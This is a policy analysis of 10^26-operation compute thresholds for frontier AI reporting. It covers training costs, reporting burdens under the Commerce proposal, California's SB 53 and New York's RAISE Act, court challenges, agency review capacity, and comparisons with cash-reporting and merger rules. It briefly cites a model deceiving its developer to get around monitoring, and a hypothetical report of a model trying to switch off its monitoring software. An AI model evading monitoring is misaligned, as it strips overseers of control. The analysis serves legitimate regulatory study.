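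Five of the twelve developers are based outside the United States: ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. They made 7 of the 33 models. Both forecasts count models worldwide, so an American agency would receive fewer reports than forecast if foreign developers stay out of the American market or ignore the law. If the foreign share stays the same, about 7 of the 34 new models in 2028 would be foreign.

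Modified versions could push the number of reports in the other direction. Epoch AI counts a model only if it involved a new training run, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a refined version of V3, as one model. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the American threshold, that would be about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. A law that required a report on every significant update could easily double or triple the count, even if no one trained a new model from scratch.

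A revenue floor reduces the number of companies covered, but its effect depends on which duties it limits. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller ones are exempt even if they cross 10^26. Under California's SB 53, according to MultiState (2025), developers of frontier models must publish transparency reports, and only those above $500 million must also write detailed safety frameworks, so a small developer that crosses the threshold still has to report.

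Neither law's revenue floor exempts a large company's tenth or twentieth covered model. If most excess models come from OpenAI, Google and similar companies, the floor protects small businesses but leaves the agency with nearly as many reports to read.

### What a 10^26 run costs

The price of a training run determines when smaller companies can reach the threshold. The figures Epoch AI used in its projection allow a rough estimate. An H100, with its share of the server and network, cost about $24,000 to $48,000 and lost 36% of its value a year. At the midpoint of $36,000, each chip lost about $13,000 in its first year. A run of 10^26 operations uses about 8,000 chip-years, so it would have cost about $104 million in mid-2023, when models trained on these chips began to appear.

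Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which brings the cost down to about $28 million in late 2026. Heim and Koessler's mid-2024 estimate of $70 million, reduced at the same rate, comes to the same figure. This agreement supports the starting price but not the rate of decline, because both calculations assume the same rate.

The estimate is sensitive to how efficiently the developer uses its chips. If the chips run at 20% to 60% of their rated speed, and the original price per chip was anywhere in Epoch's range, the cost is between $13 million and $75 million. These figures exclude electricity, staff and failed runs.

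If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the central cost estimate would fall to about $13 million in late 2028, below $10 million around mid-2029, and to $1 million in about 2035. The actual decline will be less smooth. Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

To build a competitive model, a company has to pay for experiments before the final training run as well as for the run itself. Companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for this pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research computing to final training runs, as expected, but Z.ai did not. With so few companies to compare, it is hard to say how much cheaper it is to follow the leaders.

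The falling price undermines an assumption in the case for SB 53. A statement in a California Legislature analysis of the bill defended the bill's scope by saying that companies at 10^26 operations were "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. That may be true of the leading companies' total spending, but a single run at the threshold now costs much less.

The vetoed SB 1047 guarded against this by also requiring that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, only the legislature could change that figure. At today's cost of $28 million for 10^26 operations, the bill would cover a model only if its training used more than about 3.6 × 10^26 operations.

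## What reporting costs developers

The case for tolerating excess coverage depends on reports being cheap to produce, but few people have estimated their cost. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did so in September 2024, when it proposed a rule to carry out the reporting duties in Biden's executive order. California and New York have since passed laws that require different paperwork, and all three schemes impose burdens beyond staff hours.

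### One developer under the Commerce proposal

Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have to notify the bureau by the 15th of April, July, October and January of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. For example, a company that decided in March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August and finish it in November would email its first notice by April 15, about four months before the run began.

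The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the training work, model weights and red-team results that Biden's order named, and anything else relevant to national security or the model's safety. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them, and another 14 each time the correction fell short. It would have seven days to respond to a request for clarification, but could ask for more time.

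If questions arrived on May 1, the answers would be due on May 31. Corrections requested on June 10 would be due on June 24, and clarification requested on July 1 would be due on July 8, a week before the second quarterly notice. The October and January notices would cover the run while it was under way and after it ended, and each could prompt more questions. After that, the company would have nothing to report but would have to confirm this for seven quarters, until October of the third year. One training run would have produced four notices and seven confirmations over two and a half years. A company that trained a covered model every year would have to file every quarter for as long as it kept doing so.

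The rule also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A developer with its own cluster of that size would have had to report on the hardware as well as the model.

No company ever went through this cycle, because the department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Some companies had answered an earlier version, a mandatory survey that the bureau sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this survey a pilot. The proposal doesn't include the hours those companies spent on it, which would be the best evidence on cost.

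### Pricing 5,000 hours

The bureau estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and it thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. If only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours. The proposal doesn't break the hours down by task, so it is hard to tell what work the bureau expected to take up the time.

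At an assumed $150 an hour, 333 hours of paperwork cost $50,000. At $300 an hour, which is probably closer to the average rate for a mix of lawyers, security staff and AI engineers, they cost $100,000. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $28 million in late 2026, so the paperwork would add between 0.2% and 0.4% to the cost of the run. Neither figure includes the cost of red-team tests, because the rule required companies to report only the results of tests they had done.

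The Computer & Communications Industry Association told the bureau that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It argued that the information was complex, the questions were broad, and a quarterly schedule would make both problems worse, but it didn't offer its own figure. The association was lobbying for a lighter schedule, so it had a reason to call the burden heavy. Its complaint is still plausible, because the list of subjects was open-ended and answers about security or dangerous capabilities would have to go through several departments before anyone signed them.

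CCIA's requests give a better idea of what worried its members. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, 60 days to answer questions, and permission simply to confirm that a previously reported model was still in operation. It did not ask the bureau to abandon the rule or raise the threshold. For a company whose largest models would be covered anyway, reporting less often would probably save more work than a higher threshold.

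Whether a fixed threshold is worth keeping could depend on the disputed number of hours each report takes. In the earlier break-even calculation, updating the threshold becomes worthwhile at 50 excess models a year if a report costs $100,000, and at about 17 if it takes 1,000 hours and costs $300,000. Under the higher forecast of 68 excess models a year, updating is worthwhile even at $100,000. Under the lower forecast of 19, it is worthwhile at $300,000 but not at $100,000, so the answer depends on whether the bureau's untested estimate was too low by a factor of three.

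This calculation probably overstates the work involved, because the bureau's hours are per company and the forecasts are for numbers of models. A company that already reports on its flagship model can reuse most of its answers about security and testing when it reports on a smaller one, so the second report might take 50 hours instead of 333. A company that crosses the threshold for the first time has no earlier answers to reuse. Excess coverage therefore adds fairly little work if the extra model is OpenAI's tenth, but much more if it is a start-up's first.

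The bureau expected the rule to cover few start-ups. It certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small entities because they seldom have access to so much computing power. It accepted that the number of covered developers would grow, but said the Secretary of Commerce would update the threshold, which "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time."

A compute threshold fixed in a statute has no such limit. If 30 companies had models above the threshold by the end of 2028, the high end of what the forecasts imply, reporting at 333 hours each would take about 10,000 hours a year, twice the bureau's total. Some of those companies could be small. The bureau's definition of a small business included companies with up to $47 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size with willing investors could afford a $13 million training run.

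### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires far more of developers with revenue above $500 million than of smaller ones.

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a smaller developer, the report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Much of this would be on an ordinary product page. Under the law, developers can also include this information in a model card or system card, which many already publish with a new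 model. A day or two should be enough to prepare the report.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer of an outdated model may never have anything to report. It must still tell the employees who handle these risks about their whistleblower rights, and it can't retaliate against them for using those rights.

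A developer with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, must also write and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from using its models internally. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

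The developer's transparency reports must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must also give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to these large developers. A smaller company that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that provision.

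The California Legislature found that the major developers already wrote and published such frameworks voluntarily, so for them SB 53 mainly adds deadlines, legal review and the quarterly summaries. One framework can also cover all of a developer's frontier models, so each additional model adds little work. The law would be most wasteful for a large company whose main business is not AI. If tuning an open model made Airbnb a frontier developer, its revenue would put it in the upper tier, and it would have to write a catastrophic-risk framework.

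There seems to be no public figure yet for what SB 53 has cost developers in its first year. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on safety incidents and the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints, but neither has to record compliance costs. The California Department of Technology must consider input from industry and academics when it recommends whether to change the threshold, so it could ask developers how many hours they spent on compliance. If it doesn't, the Legislature will have to decide whether to update the threshold without knowing how much over-inclusion costs.

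### What New York adds

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

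Much of the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost word for word the same as SB 53. The main differences are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having reason to believe it occurred |
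| Ownership and contact filing | None | Every two years, for large developers |
| Payment toward the agency's costs | None | A share from each large developer |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in New York |
| New reporting duties | Need a new law | A state office can add them by regulation |

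Bloomberg Government's account of New York's revenue floor is accurate for the framework, the ownership filing and the penalties. But the amended text requires smaller frontier developers, too, to publish the basic transparency report and report safety incidents.

The payment toward the agency's costs could easily exceed all the other costs of reporting. New York will divide the cost of running the new office in the Department of Financial Services, including the cost of handling reports, among the large developers. The act doesn't set an amount. If the office cost $3 million a year and six companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, about five times the cost of 333 hours at $300 an hour.

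A large developer must have a current ownership filing to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The filing covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the requirement is only a little like licensing. The office's power to add reporting duties matters more to the argument about light duties, because the burden of reporting in New York in 2030 will depend partly on what the office requires by then.

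### Costs that hours leave out

Disclosure can hurt a company even if the paperwork takes little time, because it can give competitors valuable information, such as when a large training run will start or how the company tests its models. xAI made a similar complaint when it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, reply that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, not source code, weights or trade secrets, and they compare it to an ingredient label.

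Laws with a compute threshold protect trade secrets more than AB 2013's critics might expect. The Commerce Department would have kept everything it received confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from public-records requests, and both let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Redaction adds some work, because the developer has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the original for five years.

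Legal confidentiality doesn't keep out hackers, however. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" but planned to have companies email their notices. CCIA asked the department to provide a safer way to submit them, publish its security protocols and commit to collecting no more data than necessary. These requests are sensible, and California already limits access to internal risk summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. Even with such safeguards, a government file on how a dozen companies protect their model weights would be an attractive target. Reports on excess models could add to the risk, because a company may well protect its outdated models the same way it protects its newest one.

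Developers may also worry about being sued over what they write. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers will want to check every sentence of a risk summary. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum fine is $1 million, so even a 1% chance of a violation would add an expected cost of at most $10,000. The fine for failing to follow one's own framework may be a bigger problem. It gives a company a reason to promise as little as possible, which makes the report less useful but not much cheaper to produce.

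Another complaint is that developers will have to report the same information to several states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws in California and New York with SB 315, a similar bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026. Incident reports are due within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and both states require separate filings on ownership. The extra work is limited because the definitions largely match and one published framework can satisfy more than one state. A developer that investigates an incident in time for New York's deadline will usually have done the work needed for California's report as well.

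Federal law could remove some of the remaining overlap. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, although New York would still require a copy. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would exempt developers with $50 million or less in revenue from all of its frontier duties. But its definition of a safety incident differs from the states', so if it passed without overriding their laws, developers would have to apply two tests to the same event.

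The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, objected that the Commerce proposal asked who owned and possessed a model's weights, which may have no clear answer for an open-source model built by many people in different countries. It warned that central reporting could discourage volunteers from contributing. The criticism of that question is fair, but a training run that costs $28 million normally has an organization paying for it that can file a report. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by putting the duties on whoever trained the model.

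Reporting rules don't yet affect most universities because few can pay for a 10^26-operation training run. The Commerce proposal would have covered academic institutions, and SB 53 has no exemption for them. New York's exemption covers only institutions in the state, so a Massachusetts university whose model operated in New York would not qualify. If the price of a 10^26 run falls to $1 million around 2035, many universities could afford one. The Commerce paperwork, at $100,000 a year, would then cost a tenth as much as the run, while SB 53's seven-item report would still be a minor expense.

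### When a cheap duty is still too broad

A reporting law can be unconstitutional because it covers too many people, even if each filing takes almost no effort. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities send the Attorney General the names and addresses of their major donors. The charities already prepared that list for the federal tax authorities, so sending a copy was easy, and the state had promised to keep it confidential. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to file the list. California said it needed the lists to detect fraud, but the trial court found no case in which having a list before an investigation began had helped the investigation.

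The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a disclosure requirement has a substantial relation to an important interest and is narrowly tailored to it. By six votes to three, the justices found that California's requirement was not narrowly tailored. The state could have asked a charity for its list once it had some reason for suspicion, and the convenience of having every list on file did not justify collecting them all. The state's promise to keep the lists confidential did not change the outcome, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online.

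The decision counts against the view that a light duty excuses excess coverage. A compute law that collected confidential reports on 34 new models a year to monitor 15 of them, and whose agency never used the rest, would have a similar mismatch between what it collected and what it used. But the charities won because donors who feared exposure might stop supporting a cause, which burdens freedom of association, and a developer that reports the date of a training run has no donors to expose.

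Courts usually apply a more lenient test to disclosures about a business's own products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The rule does not have to fit its purpose tightly, so some over-inclusion is acceptable. A light duty helps because it is less likely to be unduly burdensome.

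Whether a court would use that test for an AI law may depend on what the law makes developers write. The seven items in SB 53's basic report are plainly factual. Assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires judgment, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, accepted a similar argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. SB 53's frameworks and risk summaries are therefore more vulnerable than its basic report. The law is severable, so a court could strike down one part and leave the others in force.

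A federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued, and the company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the same appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California argues for a more lenient one. A broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue over other disclosure laws.

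The early signs favor California. At a hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Judges' questions don't always predict their rulings, and the decision may settle less than either side hopes because xAI is appealing only the refusal to block the law temporarily.

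xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes a complaint that goes beyond compelled speech. The company argued that Colorado was regulating development that took place entirely outside the state. A developer could try the same argument against a compute threshold, because the training run that triggers the duty may happen in a data center on the other side of the country. New York has tried to limit this problem by applying its act only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

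These cases show a risk that is missing from the comparison between the cost of excess reports and the cost of updating the threshold. If twenty excess reports cost $100,000 each, the waste is $2 million. But if a court finds the law too broad, partly because it required those twenty reports, the state could also lose the reports on the most advanced models.

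## Whether agencies can use the reports they receive

Reports on the most advanced models are useful only if somebody at the agency reads them and can act on them. Suppose a large developer sends its quarterly summary of the risks from using its own models internally. It reports that its newest model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 3 of 10,000 test runs, up from 1 the previous quarter.

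The reviewer first has to check that the summary is complete, for example that it covers every model the company's staff use. The reviewer then has to interpret the result, since a rise from 1 to 3 could easily be chance, or the company may have made its test harder. The reviewer would also want to compare the figure with other developers' results, which may come from quite different tests. That will probably mean sending the company questions and waiting for answers. Finally, someone has to decide what to do.

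If a law only requires reporting, the agency can't order the developer to stop using the model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's new AI office can pass incident reports to other parts of government, including the attorney general, and from January 2028 it must write an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. A company that broke the law may face a penalty, but otherwise the agency can only use what it learns from a report to inform later decisions.

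### Who receives AI reports

In California, reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates the response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed 1,914 positions for the office, including two for SB 53 at $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The two employees would set up one channel for safety incidents and another for confidential risk summaries. The description of the request doesn't mention analysing the incidents or summaries submitted.

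The fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out the office's costs because of late amendments. The Legislature therefore considered the burden on developers without an estimate of the office's cost of receiving their reports.

California's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, would get more under the proposed budget, with eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year. The department also expects to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. Neither agency's request was final in March 2026, when the committee's staff recommended holding both open.

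New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026 and said more staff would join in the coming weeks and months (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Employees elsewhere in the department were already working on the law.

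The regulator has expanded a specialist team before. In Asrow (2026), *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, the department's acting superintendent told legislators that it had tripled the headcount of its virtual currency team while she led that work. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will work with the office to review companies' safety frameworks. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

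No federal agency now receives mandatory reports under a compute threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have received them under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. CCIA, a trade association, warned that quarterly reports would burden the bureau as well as the companies, because the bureau's staff would have to review large amounts of information quickly. CCIA wanted fewer reports for its members' sake, but staffing and budgets in the states suggest that its concern about agency workload was reasonable.

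### How much ten people can read

A rough calculation shows how many covered models an agency could follow. Suppose it has ten reviewers, far more than California proposed for its emergency services office. After leave, training and meetings, each has 1,500 hours a year for reports, or 15,000 in total. Suppose also that developers report quarterly on each covered model, and that a reviewer needs 80 hours, or two working weeks, to deal with one report properly. These are assumptions, and no agency has published actual figures. The numbers of models are the median forecasts for 2028.

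| Models that must report in 2028 | Reports a year | Hours needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New that year: 34 | 136 | 10,880 | 8 |
| New that year or the year before: 57 | 228 | 18,240 | 13 |
| All ever covered: 81 | 324 | 25,920 | 18 |

Ten reviewers could handle the new models with about 4,000 hours to spare. If every model ever covered stayed in the system, the reviewers would be almost 11,000 hours short. On these assumptions, they could keep up only if each model left the system in less than two years.

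At four reports a year, each model takes 320 hours a year to review, so the ten reviewers can handle about 47 models. In the median forecast, the number of models reaches 47 at the end of 2027.

Quarterly deadlines make the shortage worse because the reports arrive together. The ten reviewers have 3,750 hours a quarter. If 34 reports arrived on the same day, the reviewers would finish the last one more than nine weeks later. With 81 reports, they would need about 22 weeks, so the next batch would arrive before they finished and the backlog would grow every quarter.

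The result depends heavily on the assumption that each report takes 80 hours to review. A report on an old model that has hardly changed should take much less time than a first report. If each new model's first report took 80 hours and every other report took 20, the reports on all 81 models would take only 8,520 hours, and ten reviewers would have plenty of time. CCIA asked that companies be able simply to confirm that a previously reported model was still in operation, and this would help the agency too. But a reviewer can safely skim an old model's report only if the developer has clearly marked what changed.

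The forecast could also be wrong. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, warned that governments that underestimate the number of covered models may not build enough capacity. Fully reviewing 148 models, the top of their 90% interval for 2028, would take 47,360 hours, or 32 reviewers.

California's budget requests come to between $275,000 and $309,000 per position. At $300,000, the 320 hours that one model takes each year would cost the agency about $64,000. The earlier break-even figure for updating the threshold, 50 excess models a year, included $100,000 per model for the developer's paperwork but nothing for the agency's review. Adding the $64,000 lowers that figure to about 30. This is still between the lower and higher forecasts of excess coverage for 2028, which are 19 and 68 models, so the agency's costs make a fixed threshold harder to defend but don't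 establish whether updating it would save money.

The state laws require much less reading than this. Under California's and New York's laws, each large developer sends one summary of internal-use risks a quarter, however many models it has, though covering more models might make the summary longer. Twelve such companies would send 48 summaries a year. At 80 hours each, reading them would take 3,840 hours, or less than three reviewers' time. California's two proposed employees would have 3,000 hours a year between them if they did nothing else.

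The summaries may also come less often than every quarter. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the agency to agree to it. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking New York for a less frequent schedule. If the agency has fallen behind, it would have its own reason to agree, and it could then receive less information without any change in the law.

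### When routine reports hide the important one

An agency with too many reports can read each one less carefully or read only some of them. In the example with 81 models and 324 reports, ten reviewers could spend about 46 hours on each report instead of 80, or spend the full 80 hours on 187 of them. If one report contained an important warning and the reviewers chose which to read at random, they would have a 42% chance of missing it.

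Reviewers would do better than that by starting with the newest and largest models. But they would be more likely to miss a warning about an older model, such as one whose developer had just given it access to new tools. The excess reports would then take up some of the agency's attention without providing the broader coverage that might justify them.

A related problem arises in banking. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering and can be fined if they don't. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the effect of setting these fines too high. In the model, banks protect themselves by reporting less suspicious transactions, which makes the reports less useful to the investigators who pick targets from them.

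A simplified version of the bank's decision shows why. Let p be the probability that a transaction is laundering, k the cost of reporting it, and F the fine for failing to report one that was. If the authorities always find out, the bank saves money by reporting whenever

pF > k

or, equivalently, whenever p is greater than k/F. If a report costs $50 and the fine is $5,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $50,000, it reports anything above 0.1%.

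Suppose the lower fine produces 1,000 reports, 100 of them about real laundering, and the higher fine produces 10,000 reports, 150 of them about real laundering. Investigators have time to follow up only 500 reports and can't tell in advance which ones concern real laundering. They would find about 50 cases under the lower fine and only 7 or 8 under the higher one, even though the banks had reported more of the laundering.

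Takáts found the empirical evidence consistent with his model, but stricter supervision doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Some banks had probably been reporting too little. Regulators may therefore get better information by checking how companies decide what to report than by threatening larger fines.

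The model doesn't fit a compute threshold well, because a developer has no choice about which AI models to report. An AI model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is covered whether its developer thinks it is dangerous or harmless, and a larger fine doesn't change how many are above the threshold. Excess reports come from growth in training compute, not from overcautious reporting. A compute-based report also carries less information than a bank's report of a suspicious transaction, because the bank has at least judged that something looks wrong.

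Over-reporting is more likely where the AI laws require judgment. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident starts once a developer has reason to believe that one occurred. This should usually be clear for deaths and injuries, but it is much less clear whether a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Fines for large developers go up to $3 million, so their lawyers will probably tell them to report doubtful cases.

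Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to New York's office, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains. California must set up a similar channel. People outside the company face no fine for staying silent, but they may not know the legal definition of an incident or which models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A widely shared story about a misbehaving chatbot could bring in more reports in a week than developers send in a year. Raising the compute threshold would do little to reduce these reports, because people could still send them about models below it.

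### Fifty years of a fixed cash threshold

A closer comparison for compute thresholds is the rule that American banks, casinos and some other businesses must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, even if nothing about them looks suspicious. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. In 2023 dollars, the original threshold would be about $72,880.

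Businesses filed 12.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation doesn't explain all of the increase, because software that detects linked transactions and changes in how people use cash also affected the total. But GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

Law enforcement agencies access very few of these reports. Businesses filed 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through the Treasury's online portal. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Including access to those copies, agencies accessed less than 3% of the 167 million during 2023. Even after nine years, agencies had accessed only 7.6% of the reports from 2014.

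These figures measure use imperfectly. In one agency's system, loading a page that includes a report counts as access even if nobody reads the report, and a portal user can download 5,000 reports at once. But an investigator can also read a report's main details on the portal's search screen without leaving a record.

The reports are also more useful than the percentages suggest. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. It estimated from their answers that 96% of agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years and that 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation. Investigators search for a suspect's name and open the few reports that match, so the archive can be useful even if most reports stay unopened. However, GAO also estimated that 90% of agencies could have used banks' suspicious activity reports instead, and that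 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

More recent figures from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators show the same pattern. In 66.8% of their fiscal year 2025 investigations, the main subject had a cash report on file (Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*). But only 11.7% began directly with a filing under the bank reporting law, and that figure includes reports of suspicious activity (CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). The filings mostly help with cases investigators have already opened.

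A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would be a crude way to select the useful ones. GAO found that a $20,000 threshold would have cut filings by 65% in 2023. That year, agencies accessed about 3.4% of the reports on amounts above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller amounts, which isn't a large difference. The gap between types of filer was wider. Agencies accessed nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as check cashers, and less than 3% of those from banks and credit unions. The tax investigators told GAO that a higher threshold would harm their investigations and leave them with fewer leads to review. In nearly half of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a report on less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today.

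An AI agency may see the same with training compute, but it would need records to find out. GAO criticized the Treasury for not using its access data to judge which cash reports were useful. California and New York could record from the start which reports led their staff to ask a question, warn another agency or recommend a change in the law. After two or three years, they would have evidence on whether the older models' reports were worth collecting.

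The history of the cash threshold also bears on whether lawmakers will update a light rule when its errors become expensive. The Treasury can change the $10,000 figure by regulation, without Congress. It considered whether to do so in 2004 and asked users of the reports about it in 2019, but left the figure unchanged both times. One reason may be that the law enforcement agencies that use the reports don't pay for them. An estimated 76% told GAO that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime.

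Each report is also cheap. GAO used the Treasury's own estimates to calculate an average cost of about $3.40, although most of the banks and credit unions that discussed the figure estimated $10 to $81. Across 20.9 million reports, that range comes to between about $71 million and $1.7 billion a year. A small cost per report can therefore add up to a large total without giving any one filer much reason to oppose the rule. This is a problem for the case for fixed thresholds, which depends on lawmakers noticing when tolerating the errors has become worse than updating the threshold.

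The threshold is still $10,000, but pressure to raise it has grown recently. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties urged the director of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau to raise it, and she replied that officials might do so, although a pending rule proposal didn't include the change (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

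The same bureau has lowered the threshold to $1,000 for money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, where it expects to find cartel money. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, each order lasts up to 180 days, and the latest runs until March 1, 2027. The bureau has to decide each time whether to renew the order, which it never has to do with the national threshold.

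### A threshold that Congress did raise

Merger notification also began with a fixed threshold. Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The main threshold stayed at $15 million for more than two decades. Congress then raised it to $50 million, effective February 2001, and indexed it to the size of the economy starting in 2005.

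Companies notified the agencies of about 4,900 transactions in fiscal year 2000 and about 1,200 in fiscal year 2002. The higher threshold caused only part of the drop, because the merger boom of the late 1990s ended at the same time.

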